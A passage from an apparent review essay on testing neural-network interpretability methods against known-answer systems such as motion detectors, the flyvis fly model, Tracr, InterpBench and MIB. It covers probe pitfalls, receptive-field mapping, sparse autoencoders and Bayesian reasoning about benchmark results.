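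Two slanted filters that match the rightward grating and are a quarter of a cycle apart give outputs of $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$, in suitable units, for a rightward grating with starting phase $\varphi$. For a leftward grating, both outputs are zero if the clip covers a whole number of cycles in both space and time. The sum of the squares is therefore 1 for rightward motion and 0 for leftward motion, whatever the phase. The motion energy model subtracts the same sum for the mirror-image filters, which gives exactly +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion and so explains all of the variance.

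The information about direction is in the products of the contrasts at different points and different times, which squaring a slanted filter's output produces. Squaring each point's contrast separately would not reveal the direction, because those squares have the same average for both directions.

### Why classification accuracy misleads

Researchers often report a probe's classification accuracy instead of the variance it explains. A linear classifier can be right 75% of the time on the same gratings.

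For example, a classifier could use only the filter whose output is $\cos\varphi$ for rightward gratings, and answer "right" whenever the output is above zero. Leftward gratings always give zero, so it classifies all of them correctly. Rightward gratings give a positive output for half of the phases, so it classifies half of them correctly. If both directions are equally common, the accuracy is 75%.

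No linear classifier can do better on these clips. Any weighted sum varies with phase as a cosine, so its values for each direction are symmetric around zero. If the threshold is zero or higher, at most half of the rightward gratings can produce a sum above it. If the threshold is below zero, at most half of the leftward gratings can produce a sum below it. The classifier therefore misclassifies at least half of the clips for one direction.

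Noise lowers the best possible accuracy because it pushes some of the leftward outputs above zero, so the researcher has to raise the threshold. If the noise in the filter's output has a standard deviation of one fifth of the grating's amplitude, the best accuracy with this filter is about 67%.

The classifier that scores 67% or 75% has only learned to recognise some rightward gratings by the positions of their stripes at particular moments. Its score could be mistaken for moderate evidence that the video contains direction in a linear form.

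The result also depends on how the researcher fits the classifier. Logistic regression, a common choice for probes, would end up at chance with enough data. Every clip has an equally likely twin with light and dark swapped, so reversing the sign of all the weights leaves the loss unchanged. Because the loss is convex, setting all the weights to zero, halfway between the original and reversed weights, is at least as good as either. Two researchers using linear classifiers on the same clips could therefore report accuracies of 50% and 75%.

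Random phases matter in this example because if every grating started at the same phase, the second frame would reveal the direction and a linear probe could score 100%. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports a similar problem with real models. Linear probes for motion direction scored 97.4% on SigLIP, an image model, and 98.8% on V-JEPA, which learns from video. But the position at the first time step was enough to give the answer, presumably because objects about to move right tend to start on the left. When the task was to tell whether a clip was running forwards or backwards, the probes scored 65.3% on SigLIP and 80.8% on V-JEPA, a much larger difference.

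### What a probe on T4 and T5 shows

A linear probe should work well on direction-selective T4 and T5 cells. Their average response already depends on direction, so a weighted sum is enough. Neurons in the primate brain's motion pathway are similar. In *STSBench* (2026), a linear regression predicted the direction of motion in videos from recordings of these neurons. The cosine similarity between predicted and true directions averaged 0.923, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.051 for a shuffled control.

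If a probe can decode direction from T4 and T5, the information is available there, but this doesn't show where the network computes it. Cells that receive signals from T4 and T5 may carry it too. A more powerful probe could even decode direction from cells that come before the computation. Given several frames of photoreceptor activity, a quadratic probe could compute motion energy itself and classify the gratings perfectly, even though the photoreceptors don't compute direction. A linear probe avoids most of this risk, so the first stage where one succeeds is a reasonable clue to where the computation happens.

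In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for that stage in two large video models, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. They fitted probes to every layer, using simulated videos of a ball moving in a straight line. The ball's speed was readable from the earliest layers, but its direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through. Their linear probes used activity averaged over the whole clip, which could hide direction signals in small parts of the image, so they also used probes that kept the parts separate. The mechanism in these models is unknown, so nobody can check whether the network compares the signals at the transition or whether the result only becomes easy to read there.

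In flyvis, probes could also be equally accurate on models with very different mechanisms, such as those that differ by the swap between Mi4 and Mi9 that reverses T4c's preferred direction. A probe fitted separately to each kind of model would adjust to the direction its T4c cells prefer, and could score equally well on both. Testing a probe fitted to one model on the other would probably reveal the reversal.

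A probe also doesn't show that the network uses the decoded information. Two flyvis models passed Dhawan's eight-video test without the output of their T4 and T5 cells, but a probe would probably still decode direction from those cells.

*The (Butter)fly Dream* (Niimi, 2026) gives a more striking example of information that a network has no obvious reason to use. Niimi fitted logistic regressions to the responses of all 50 flyvis models to distinguish real *Sintel* clips from altered ones. In the subtlest frame-swapping test, which only swapped two neighbouring frames out of 14, the average AUROC was 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Optic-flow training had made the swap easier to decode from the responses, though it never required the network to report whether frames were in order.

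The classifier's weights would also be a poor guide to the motion circuit. In the model Niimi examined, the ten cell types with the largest total weight included four T4 and T5 subtypes for one kind of artificial video but only one for another. Niimi presents the weights as a description of the classifier, not as a claim about the fly's mechanism. The test also doesn't measure sensitivity to the direction of motion, because it summarises each response with statistics that stay the same when the response is reversed in time.

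### What controls and interventions add

Niimi's controls are better than most. The same test gave 0.54 on flyvis networks with the fly's wiring and untrained parameters, so the wiring alone doesn't explain the 0.73. Statistics computed directly from the pixels gave 0.56, so a simple visual cue is unlikely to explain it either. The shuffled control in *STSBench* instead tests whether the regression found a pattern by chance. It can't rule out a cue in the videos, because shuffling breaks the link between direction and everything else, including any cue.

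A control task checks whether a probe's accuracy could come from its own ability to learn labels. The researcher gives each stimulus a fixed, arbitrary label and trains the same probe to predict it on new presentations. For a motion probe, the stimuli could be 100 textures, each moving in two directions, with a random half of the 200 combinations labelled A and the rest B. If the probe learns these labels almost as well as it learns direction, its success on direction is weak evidence about the network.

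Only an intervention can show whether the network uses the information a probe decodes. In flyvis, a researcher could subtract the component of T4 and T5 activity that lies along the probe's weights at every time step, then measure the change in the decoder's motion estimate. Removing a random component of the same size would provide a baseline. A large effect relative to that baseline would be good evidence that the output depends on this information. A small effect would be harder to interpret, because the network may have other copies of it.

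That seems likely in large video models. Joseph and colleagues report that changing the represented direction of motion requires coordinated changes in dozens of dimensions, because the models encode direction as a circle spread across many features. *What, Where, and How* (2026) finds a similar structure for camera motion, where moving the activity along a curved path gives more coherent results than moving it in a straight line. But it judged the results by finding the most similar real clips, which is better evidence of how the representations are arranged than of whether later layers use them.

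Joseph and colleagues also intervened on the models' attention heads, the parts that combine information from different places and times. Suppressing local processing in certain heads around the transition made the models much worse at physical and temporal tasks, but barely affected image classification. This is better evidence than a probe provides that these heads matter for processing motion, though it doesn't show what they calculate.

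### Mapping a cell with random noise

Neuroscientists often map a cell's receptive field by showing it random noise and averaging the stimuli that came just before it fired. This is the spike-triggered average. Artificial units usually have graded responses instead of spikes, so the researcher weights each stimulus by the response $r$. If $x$ lists the contrast at every point over the last few frames, the average is

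$$\text{STA}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[r\,x]}{\mathbb{E}[r]}$$

If the stimulus is Gaussian white noise, the average is proportional to $f$ for a unit that sums its inputs with weights $f$ and then rectifies the result. The method would therefore work well on this type of veto detector. The map for a detector that prefers rightward motion would show a positive region on the left and, slightly earlier, a negative region on the right. Clark and Fitzgerald note that researchers have measured slanted receptive fields like this in direction-selective cells of the cortex, the retina and the fly's visual system.

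The method finds nothing when applied to a motion energy unit. The unit's response is $r=(f\cdot x)^2+(g\cdot x)^2$, where $f$ and $g$ are its two slanted filters. Swapping light and dark in a stimulus leaves this response unchanged, so every stimulus cancels against its opposite and the average is zero. A researcher who used only this method might conclude that one of the most important units in the circuit doesn't respond to any pattern.

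Spike-triggered covariance solves this problem by measuring how the stimuli vary instead of averaging them. If the average is zero, the noise has a variance of 1 and the two filters are perpendicular with length 1, the result is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r\,xx^{\top}]}{\mathbb{E}[r]}=I+ff^{\top}+gg^{\top}$$

The weighted stimuli have a variance of 2 along each filter and 1 in every other direction. The analysis therefore shows that the unit depends on two patterns and identifies the plane they span. It can't identify $f$ and $g$ within that plane, because shifting both filters by the same phase gives another pair with the same sum of squares. This ambiguity doesn't matter for describing what the unit responds to. But the network may compute each square from several rectifiers, as the hand-built detector did, and the covariance wouldn't show those steps.

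The ambiguity is more serious for the correlator. Its output is $AB'-A'B$, with primes for the delayed signals. Since this output averages zero, the researcher skips the division and looks for the patterns that most increase or decrease $\mathbb{E}[r\,xx^{\top}]$. If the four signals are independent and equally strong in the noise, as they are with a pure delay of one frame, the two patterns that increase it are $A+B'$ and $A'-B$, and the two that decrease it are $A-B'$ and $A'+B$. (Mixtures within each pair are equally valid.)

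These are exactly the four filters of the matching motion energy model. A correlator has no unit that computes any of them, so a researcher who took them for the model's internal steps would wrongly conclude that a correlator computes motion energy. Testing with more noise wouldn't help, because the two models' outputs are identical. Emerson and colleagues could tell the models apart with a closely related analysis only because they recorded from a stage before the final subtraction. In an artificial network, researchers can map every unit and look for that stage.

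Receptive-field mapping would reveal the reversal in T4c's preferred direction that probe accuracy doesn't show. In flyvis models where T4c prefers upward motion, the map should show slow suppression by light above the cell's centre, and in models where it prefers downward motion, by light below the centre. The map wouldn't identify the cells responsible, because it treats everything between the stimulus and T4c as a black box.

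The size of the covariance matrix depends on how much of the scene the researcher includes. At flyvis's usual time step of 20 milliseconds, 300 milliseconds of input to all 721 columns is 10,815 numbers, and their covariance matrix has about 58 million distinct entries. For only the seven columns nearest a T4 cell, the input is 105 numbers and the matrix has 5,565 distinct entries.

Even an accurate receptive-field map doesn't show that a unit affects the network's performance. Lindsay cites studies of artificial networks in which the tuning of single units had much less to do with performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance.

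### Explaining networks that imitate the retina

Two studies of the retina have come closer to checking an automated explanation against known biology. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019), Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues studied networks that had learned to predict how ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, respond to natural scenes. To explain each response, they used attribution to estimate how much each type of unit in the network's first layer contributed to it, then built a smaller model from the most important types.

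Two of the responses involve motion. When a moving object suddenly reverses, ganglion cells fire a burst of spikes. When an object moves steadily, their activity is farther along its path than the retina's delays would otherwise place it. The mechanisms that Tanaka and colleagues extracted were consistent with earlier research on the retina. Their method also suggested a new hypothesis for another response, which occurs when an expected flash fails to appear.

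Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) found, in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, that the activity of units inside such networks was highly correlated with recordings from the retina's interneurons, the cells between its input and output. The networks had not been fitted to those recordings. They also reproduced several known motion responses after training only on natural scenes.

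This is encouraging for attribution, and the comparison with interneurons is a real test because the recordings were independent of the fitting. But "consistent with earlier research" is a much looser standard than agreement with a table of measured effects, because several circuits may fit the same published account. The researchers also knew those accounts in advance, which is the situation Lindsay worries about. Tanaka and colleagues used integrated gradients, which ranked connections less accurately than edge attribution patching in Dhawan's tests on flyvis. A stricter test would use the explanation to predict the effect of silencing particular interneurons, then silence them in both the network and the retina.

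### Have sparse features passed a motion test?

No published study seems to have tested sparse autoencoders on flyvis, or on any video model whose motion mechanism was already known. In the nearest work, *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of VideoMAE, a video model whose motion mechanism isn't known, and DINOv2, an image model. A DINOv2 feature that depends on only one frame can't detect which way a grating is moving.

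A standard sparse autoencoder made DINOv2's features less stable over time. The correlation between a feature's activity in one frame and the next averaged 0.435 for the original features and 0.277 for the sparse ones, a drop of 36%. Dokme and Vishwanath trace this to the rule that keeps only the 64 strongest features at each image location. A small change between frames can push a feature off that list, so a feature for a moving hand might disappear for a frame and then return. Training the autoencoder to keep nearby frames similar reduced the problem, but too much smoothing could remove the brief timing differences that a motion circuit depends on.

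They also tested whether individual features matter by removing them from a probe's input. With one of the smoother autoencoders, removing the probe's ten most heavily weighted features reduced its accuracy at classifying actions from 20.2% to 10.9%. Removing ten random features had no such effect. Because they did not change the video model itself, the experiment shows which features the probe relies on but not whether the model uses them.

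Another control by Dokme and Vishwanath shows why probe accuracy is a poor way to judge sparse features. They trained an autoencoder with a fixed, random decoder, so its feature directions were arbitrary. A probe on its features scored 19.6%, compared with 19.7% for a learned decoder, although the learned decoder reconstructed the original activity much better. Interpretability scores can also mislead. A common measure of whether each feature has a single meaning gave VideoMAE about 0.97 and DINOv2 about 0.36, but both scored about 0.68 when they used a third model to judge similarity between clips.

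*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats sparse features as hypotheses that need controlled experiments, and flyvis would allow unusually strict ones. The main difficulty is that flyvis already has a separate unit for each cell type, so there may be little superposition to undo, and an autoencoder could do well by copying its inputs. To prevent this, the experimenter could mix the 65 signals in each column with a fixed random rotation and train the autoencoder only on the mixtures, using *Sintel* clips. The experimenter would know which direction in the mixed activity corresponds to T4c and could check whether the autoencoder recovers it.

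The first score would measure how closely the learned features match the original cell types. T4 and T5 are good candidates for recovery when each subtype responds strongly to only some edges and directions. Relay cells such as Mi1 respond to edges moving in any direction, so a method that looks for rarely active features might miss them even though the circuit needs them. Tests with random-phase gratings and moving bright and dark edges, all held out from training, would show whether a feature that looks like T4c also responds like it.

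The second score would come from removing a feature while the network runs. At each time step, the experimenter would subtract the feature from the mixed activity, undo the rotation and let the simulation continue. The change in the motion estimate should match the effect of silencing the corresponding cell type. Useful baselines would be random directions of the same size, an autoencoder with a frozen random decoder, and a flyvis network with untrained parameters.

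The experiment should also include two hand-built networks with identical outputs, a correlator and a motion energy model. If an autoencoder produced a feature for rightward energy in both, that feature would misrepresent the correlator's mechanism.

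## What does a pass or a fail on a motion test show?

A pass on a motion test is weak evidence that an interpretability method works on language models, because it can succeed on a small motion network and still fail on a much larger one. A fail is usually stronger evidence against the method, unless its designers built it for a different kind of network. The test's usefulness also depends on the alternatives, and researchers already test methods on transformers with known mechanisms, which are closer to language models than flyvis is.

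### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. The programs are written in RASP, a language with one type of instruction for each kind of layer.

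One program calculates the fraction of characters so far that are x's. For the input "xacx", an MLP layer marks each x with a 1 and every other character with a 0. An attention layer then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Because the compiler assigns each step to a particular layer, researchers know the function, the algorithm and the components.

These networks are very different from trained ones, though. The compiler gives every variable its own dimensions, so there is no superposition, and most of the weights are zero. A method might find the circuit only by picking out the parts that aren't zero. Lindner and colleagues made some networks more realistic by training a projection that squeezed their activity into fewer dimensions, which created superposition. But *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the empty components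 stay empty.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues' own benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers with trained weights. Eighty-five follow Tracr programs, and the other follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers found in GPT-2. This model completes a sentence about one person giving something to another by naming the recipient.

The training method is called strict interchange intervention training. It starts with a high-level model, such as a compiled program, and assigns each of its steps to components of a new transformer. Training then runs the same experiment on both. It takes two inputs, $b$ and $s$, and runs each model on $b$ while replacing one step's value with the value it has on $s$. A loss penalises any difference between the two outputs:

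$$L_{\text{match}}=\sum_{b,s}\ell\big(H(b;\,V\leftarrow s),\;N(b;\,\Pi(V)\leftarrow s)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the high-level model, $N$ is the transformer, $V$ is the step and $\Pi(V)$ is the set of components assigned to $V$. The function $\ell$ measures how far apart the outputs are.

This loss never tests the spare components, which have no assigned step. Suppose the high-level model computes $3x+2$ in one step, and the network adds the outputs of three components. The assigned component outputs $3x+2$, and two spare ones output $x$ and $-x$. For $x=1$, the total is $5+1-1=5$. If the assigned component's value is replaced with its value for $x=4$, the total is $14+1-1=14$, which matches the high-level model's output under the same replacement. The loss is zero, even though each spare component still affects the output.

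The strict version therefore adds a second loss:

$$L_{\text{strict}}=\sum_{b,s}\ell\big(y_b,\;N(b;\,U\leftarrow s)\big)$$

where $U$ is a spare component and $y_b$ is the correct answer for $b$. In the example, giving the first spare component its value from $x=4$ changes the total from 5 to $5+4-1=8$. The loss penalises this, so training pushes the spare components to stop responding to the input. A third loss checks the network's ordinary answers.

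Gupta and colleagues trained their main networks until the networks passed all of these tests on a separate set of inputs. These networks' weights looked much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than Tracr's did. The networks also responded more like ordinary ones when the researchers ablated the components a circuit-discovery method had rejected.

However, the known answer is less certain than Tracr's. The strict loss stops the contributions of components outside the planted circuit from varying between inputs, but those components can still supply a constant that the rest of the network needs. Gupta and colleagues found that only components in the planted circuit mattered when they replaced activity with its average, but that some components outside it also mattered when they replaced activity with zero. They suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, though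 replacing activity with zero is widely considered unreliable.

They then tested five circuit-discovery methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which intervenes directly on connections to see which ones matter, performed best. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while plain edge attribution patching did poorly.

### Testing methods on real language models

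MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, mainly uses four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Nobody planted a mechanism in these models, so MIB cannot check a proposed circuit against a known one. Its circuit track instead scores the faithfulness of circuits of different sizes. Random circuits scored about 0.7 on the distance score (CMD), where 0 is perfect.

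Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients was the best method on average. On the sentence-completion task in Llama, it scored 0.00 after rounding, and plain edge attribution patching was almost as good at 0.01.

The second track tests whether a method can locate a given variable in a model's activity. For addition, the proposed variable records whether to carry a one, as in 17 + 25 but not 30 + 47. If a researcher runs the model on the first sum but inserts the value of the carry variable from the second, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is how often the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

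Distributed alignment search did best on this track. It learns which directions of activity correspond to a variable by training on examples of such swaps. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's ordinary units. For a variable that records the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, distributed alignment search averaged 79% in the model Gemma 2, compared with 56% for ordinary units and 48% for sparse autoencoder features.

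No method found the carry variable convincingly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not contain it, or may represent it in a form these methods can't find. If the mechanism were known, researchers could tell whether the method or the hypothesis was wrong.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that later entries improved on some of these results. The strongest circuit entries averaged the scores of several methods, or discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. No entry was best on every metric. On the variable track, nonlinear methods raised the average score for finding a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. But very flexible methods, like powerful probes, may find variables that the model doesn't contain, so some of this gain could come from the method learning the variable itself.

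### How the tests compare

| Test | Certainty of the answer | Training | Independent evidence for the answer | Similarity to large language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr | Complete | None, apart from optional compression | The program, which exists before the network | Same architecture, but tiny and mostly empty |
| InterpBench | High for the interventions used in training, lower for zero ablation | Forced to follow a chosen circuit | The program, plus interventions on the finished network | Same architecture, but small and with one task per network |
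| MIB's language models | No known circuit | Ordinary | None beyond the effects of interventions | High, since they are language models |
| Flyvis | Exact for measured effects, uncertain for the mechanism | Trained on video with fixed wiring | Experiments on flies, which individual models often fail to match | Low, with a different architecture and task |

No test is best in every column. Flyvis is the only test whose answer comes partly from studying a natural system, but it is the least like a language model. A hand-built motion detector would have an answer as certain as Tracr's, but that answer would not come from biological evidence.

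Methods also rank differently on different tests. Adding integrated gradients to edge attribution patching helped a lot on InterpBench and made little difference on the Llama task. In Dhawan's tests on flyvis, plain edge attribution patching generally did better than integrated gradients. A researcher who chose a method for language models from the flyvis results alone might choose the wrong one.

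For MIB, Mueller and colleagues trained one transformer with a known circuit, in the style of InterpBench. A method that measures each connection's effect by patching it directly had an AUROC of only 0.28 on this network, below the 0.44 for random scores. Yet the same method had the best distance score, 0.02, on the sentence-completion task in GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues say they ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may explain some of its failures. It's hard to conclude more from a single network.

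The good GPT-2 score is also inconclusive, because the wrong circuit can score high on faithfulness. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four automatic methods on language-model tasks. Depending on the method, the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well scored as more faithful in 13% to 24% of pairs. They also selected 100 persistent errors of this kind, and restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of them.

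The error can be much worse with a planted circuit. On one InterpBench task with zero ablation, Geng and colleagues found that an altered circuit scored higher than the planted one in 72% of comparisons. The altered circuits that scored higher matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. MIB's circuit track uses replacement values from other inputs, which cause fewer errors than zeros do, but its language models have no planted circuits that would reveal the remaining errors.

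### How much should one result change our beliefs?

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a pass or a fail on a motion test should change our estimate of whether a method works on language models. As an invented example, suppose that 30 out of 100 interpretability methods work on language models, and that 90% of the methods that work and 60% of those that don't pass the motion test.

Then 27 of the 30 working methods pass, and so do 42 of the other 70. If a method passes, the probability that it works on language models is

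$$P(\text{works}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.30\times0.9}{0.30\times0.9+0.70\times0.6}=\frac{0.27}{0.69}\approx0.39$$

If it fails, the probability is

$$P(\text{works}\mid\text{fail})=\frac{0.30\times0.1}{0.30\times0.1+0.70\times0.4}=\frac{0.03}{0.31}\approx0.10$$

A pass raises the probability that a method works on language models from 0.30 to 0.39, while a fail lowers it to about 0.10. A pass has less effect because most methods pass whether or not they work on language models. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.6=1.5$, and a fail divides them by $0.4/0.1=4$.

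Nobody knows the real pass rates. Measuring them would require methods already known to work or fail on language models, and the test is needed because researchers lack that knowledge. The calculation still shows that a stricter test would help. If it let through only 30% of the methods that don't work, without failing more of those that do, a pass would raise the probability that a method works to 0.56 and a fail would lower it to 0.06. One way to make the test stricter is to require correct predictions about new interventions.

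Passing the same test on ten flyvis models is weaker evidence than ten independent passes, which would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.96. The models share an architecture, a wiring map and a training task, so a method that suits one of them for reasons that don't apply to language models will probably suit the others too. Testing more flyvis models mainly shows how reliable the method is on flyvis. Passing on flyvis, InterpBench and a language model would be better evidence, because those tests are less likely to favour a method for the same irrelevant reason.

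### When a fail means less

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis. They say that methods that can't find the circuits in its small networks won't give faithful results in the best language models either. This is plausible if large models pose all the difficulties of small ones and more, but less convincing if the small networks pose difficulties that large models don't.

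Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in InterpBench's networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. A method that relies on gradients could therefore fail because of the training procedure. Plain edge attribution patching, which did poorly on InterpBench, came close to a perfect score on some of MIB's language-model tasks. Those scores measure only faithfulness, so they don't show that it found the right mechanism, but they make its failure on InterpBench weaker evidence against the method.

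A motion test could be unfair in similar ways. Flyvis may have little superposition for sparse autoencoders to undo, and it has no attention layers, so a method built around them could not be applied.

In the invented example, suppose a method is so specific to language models that it has only a 65% chance of passing the motion test even if it works on them. Its chance of passing if it doesn't work on them is still 60%. Either result then barely changes the probability that the method works on language models. A pass raises it from 0.30 to only 0.32, and a fail lowers it to only 0.27.

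The reason a method fails is often more informative than its score. If a method misses a backup in flyvis because it removes one component at a time, it will have the same problem in any network with backups. But a failure caused by continuous video may not matter for text. A researcher can tell these cases apart by changing one feature of the test, for example by mixing the flyvis units before training a sparse autoencoder on them.

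The benchmark can also be wrong. Miller and colleagues' Tracr example showed that methods can seem to make mistakes because the answer key assumes a different kind of ablation. Researchers should check that the answer key and the method address the same question before counting a fail against the method.

### Would known answers discipline the field?

Much of machine learning relies on public benchmarks, which quickly expose ideas that don't work. Interpretability has had no equivalent, and several methods became popular before follow-up work showed that their results were much weaker than they looked. Supporters of known-answer tests think that networks with known mechanisms could fill this gap. Researchers would then mainly have to make the test networks realistic enough, instead of anticipating every possible mistake in every study. Jonas and Kording similarly proposed testing the tools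 of neuroscience on systems such as microprocessors.

Benchmarks offer some support for this view. An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits found by hand, showed no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep, but InterpBench showed a clear advantage for ACDC. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes circuits known by construction as the clearest established source of ground truth for methods that locate circuits. Mathematical proofs can offer stronger guarantees about a circuit's behaviour, but so far they work only on small models, and they do not establish that the circuit is the only correct one.

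Sceptics agree that these tests are worth building, but doubt that anyone could trust the scores enough to relax other scientific checks. If researchers train a network realistically, they can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, both the algorithm and the training may be unrealistic. A field that only tried to raise its InterpBench scores could end up with methods that are good at finding artificially planted circuits. With the nonlinear methods in MIB's variable track, for example, it is unclear whether a better score means better understanding.

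Some networks fall between the two options. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents 35 models that learned from ordinary text, with an architecture designed to make their units interpretable. The known units serve as a reference for methods that try to recover features, which avoids the toy tasks of many earlier tests. But this design may also make the models different from ordinary ones. Flyvis is another compromise. Its training didn't force it to use a particular algorithm, and researchers can still measure the effect of every connection class, but these measurements don't amount to a complete mechanism.

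A more radical objection is that interpretability doesn't need to predict behaviour, because researchers can already find out what a network will do by running it. This is a good reason not to give a method credit for predicting ordinary outputs. The objection is weaker for predictions about untried inputs, because there are too many to run them all.

On balance, the sceptics are right about how much to trust a score, but known-answer tests are still nearly as valuable, because they can help reject bad methods even if a high score proves little, as in the example with invented numbers. A motion benchmark would be better as a filter than as a competition for the highest score.

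### What a sound motion benchmark would report

The first requirement is to state which level of explanation the score covers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench differently from Gupta and colleagues. It gives a language-model agent a known circuit and scores whether the agent can work out what each component does, across 163 components in 84 circuits. An agent could do well at this and still be unable to find a circuit, so the scores for explaining components and for finding circuits need separate names.

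The result of a test also depends on the size of the units. On flyvis, Dhawan found that integrated gradients had an AUROC of about 0.94 for connection classes under zero ablation, but only 0.80 for whole cell types. Converting an answer from one kind of unit to another can also change it. When Geng and colleagues converted InterpBench's circuits from sets of components to sets of connections, they had to keep every outgoing connection of each component, because the listed connections alone could leave out part of the computation.

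The benchmark also has to specify the intervention, including what replaces the missing signal and which videos the replacement comes from. Hu and colleagues treat these choices as part of the evidence for any claim about a mechanism. In flyvis, a method's ranking can look excellent under one replacement and almost random under another. The benchmark should therefore report results separately for zero, held-out-mean and counterfactual replacement, each with scores that match the replacement.

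Every score needs a null model, which shows what a method could score without finding anything. *MechRL* (2026) compares each discovered circuit with a random one of the same size, and checks whether removing the circuit from the full network destroys the behaviour. The removal check would catch the incomplete answer in the OR network, because removing only $A$ changes nothing. For motion, the null models should include random circuits and networks with the fly's wiring but untrained parameters. If a method finds an equally convincing motion circuit in an untrained network that can't detect motion, its explanation of the trained network deserves little trust.

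The benchmark should report how many flyvis models a method succeeds on and how much its scores vary, because results from one model are not enough. Dhawan's cell-type search succeeded in 25 of the 50 models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 63% for the success rate. In the first ten models alone, it succeeded in six, which would give an interval of 31% to 83%. The benchmark should also disclose any selection or repair of models. For example, Garcia-Duran and colleagues' repaired model is not evidence of how often trained models have the expected tuning, because training alone did not give it that tuning.

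Finally, the test stimuli should be new to the method and its designers. MIB keeps a private test set, which for the sentence-completion task contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data. New gratings at slightly different speeds would be a weak equivalent for motion. Dhawan's held-out averages come from videos outside the test, but those videos show the same kinds of grating. In a stronger test, researchers would develop the explanation on gratings and score it on moving edges and natural video. They could also score it on the very fine gratings that reverse a correlator's response.

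## How do the internals of language models differ from a motion circuit?

Even a well-designed motion benchmark tests methods on a network that works quite differently from a language model. Flyvis has a list of cell types, wiring that stays the same for every video, and a computation that needs only a few steps between neighbouring points. A language model has no such list, its effective connections change with every input, and an answer can depend on many layers and tokens. Each difference undermines an assumption some methods rely on.

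### Features instead of cell types

In flyvis, T4c is a named cell type with a copy in each of 721 columns, so a researcher can silence it without first deciding what counts as a unit. A language model's neurons are a poor substitute for cell types because superposition can spread each feature over many of them.

Two neurons, for example, can represent three features if the features' directions are 120° apart:

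$$f_1=(1,\,0),\qquad f_2=\big(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\qquad f_3=\big(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)$$

A later layer can read each feature by taking the dot product of the activity with that feature's direction and rectifying the result. If only $f_1$ is active, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, and rectification removes the two false signals. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both active, the readout for each is only ½. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are rarely active together.

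Setting the first neuron to zero removes $f_1$, but it also weakens $f_2$ and $f_3$ from 1 to 0.75. Because this ablation changes all three features, its effect doesn't show what any one of them does.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that about 100 learned features explain most of how a small Pythia model makes verbs agree with their subjects, while it takes about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the same behaviour.

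Learned features come from a second network and depend on how researchers train it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, and features became more specific as the transcoder got larger. Anyone writing an answer key for this behaviour would first have to decide whether the model has one feature for saying "during" or several.

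Features that seem to represent the same thing can also have different effects. A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes two features that both seem to represent green but affect completely different features downstream. One of them helps the model write colour codes in software. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare features to cells in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, but warn that features are still "fuzzy", whereas cells are well defined.

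### Connections that depend on the input

The synapse strengths in flyvis don't change after training. Silent neurons transmit nothing, so the active part of the circuit varies between videos. But the wiring limits which neurons can interact directly. In a transformer, an attention head can bring information to a token from any earlier token, and the text determines which one.

Ameisen and colleagues trace circuits with attribution graphs, which show how the active features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. To make these effects additive, they freeze the attention patterns, taking as given which tokens each head attended to. The graphs therefore leave out how the attention patterns were computed, which is sometimes the most interesting step. For example, if a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies "Sally". The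 graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues say the omission makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill this gap. A head calculates an attention score from the activity $x_q$ at the current token and $x_k$ at an earlier one. If each is a sum of features, then, leaving out bias and error terms,

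$$x_q^{\top}Wx_k=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,\big(f_i^{\top}W f_j\big)$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of the features at the two tokens and $W$ contains the head's weights. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score.

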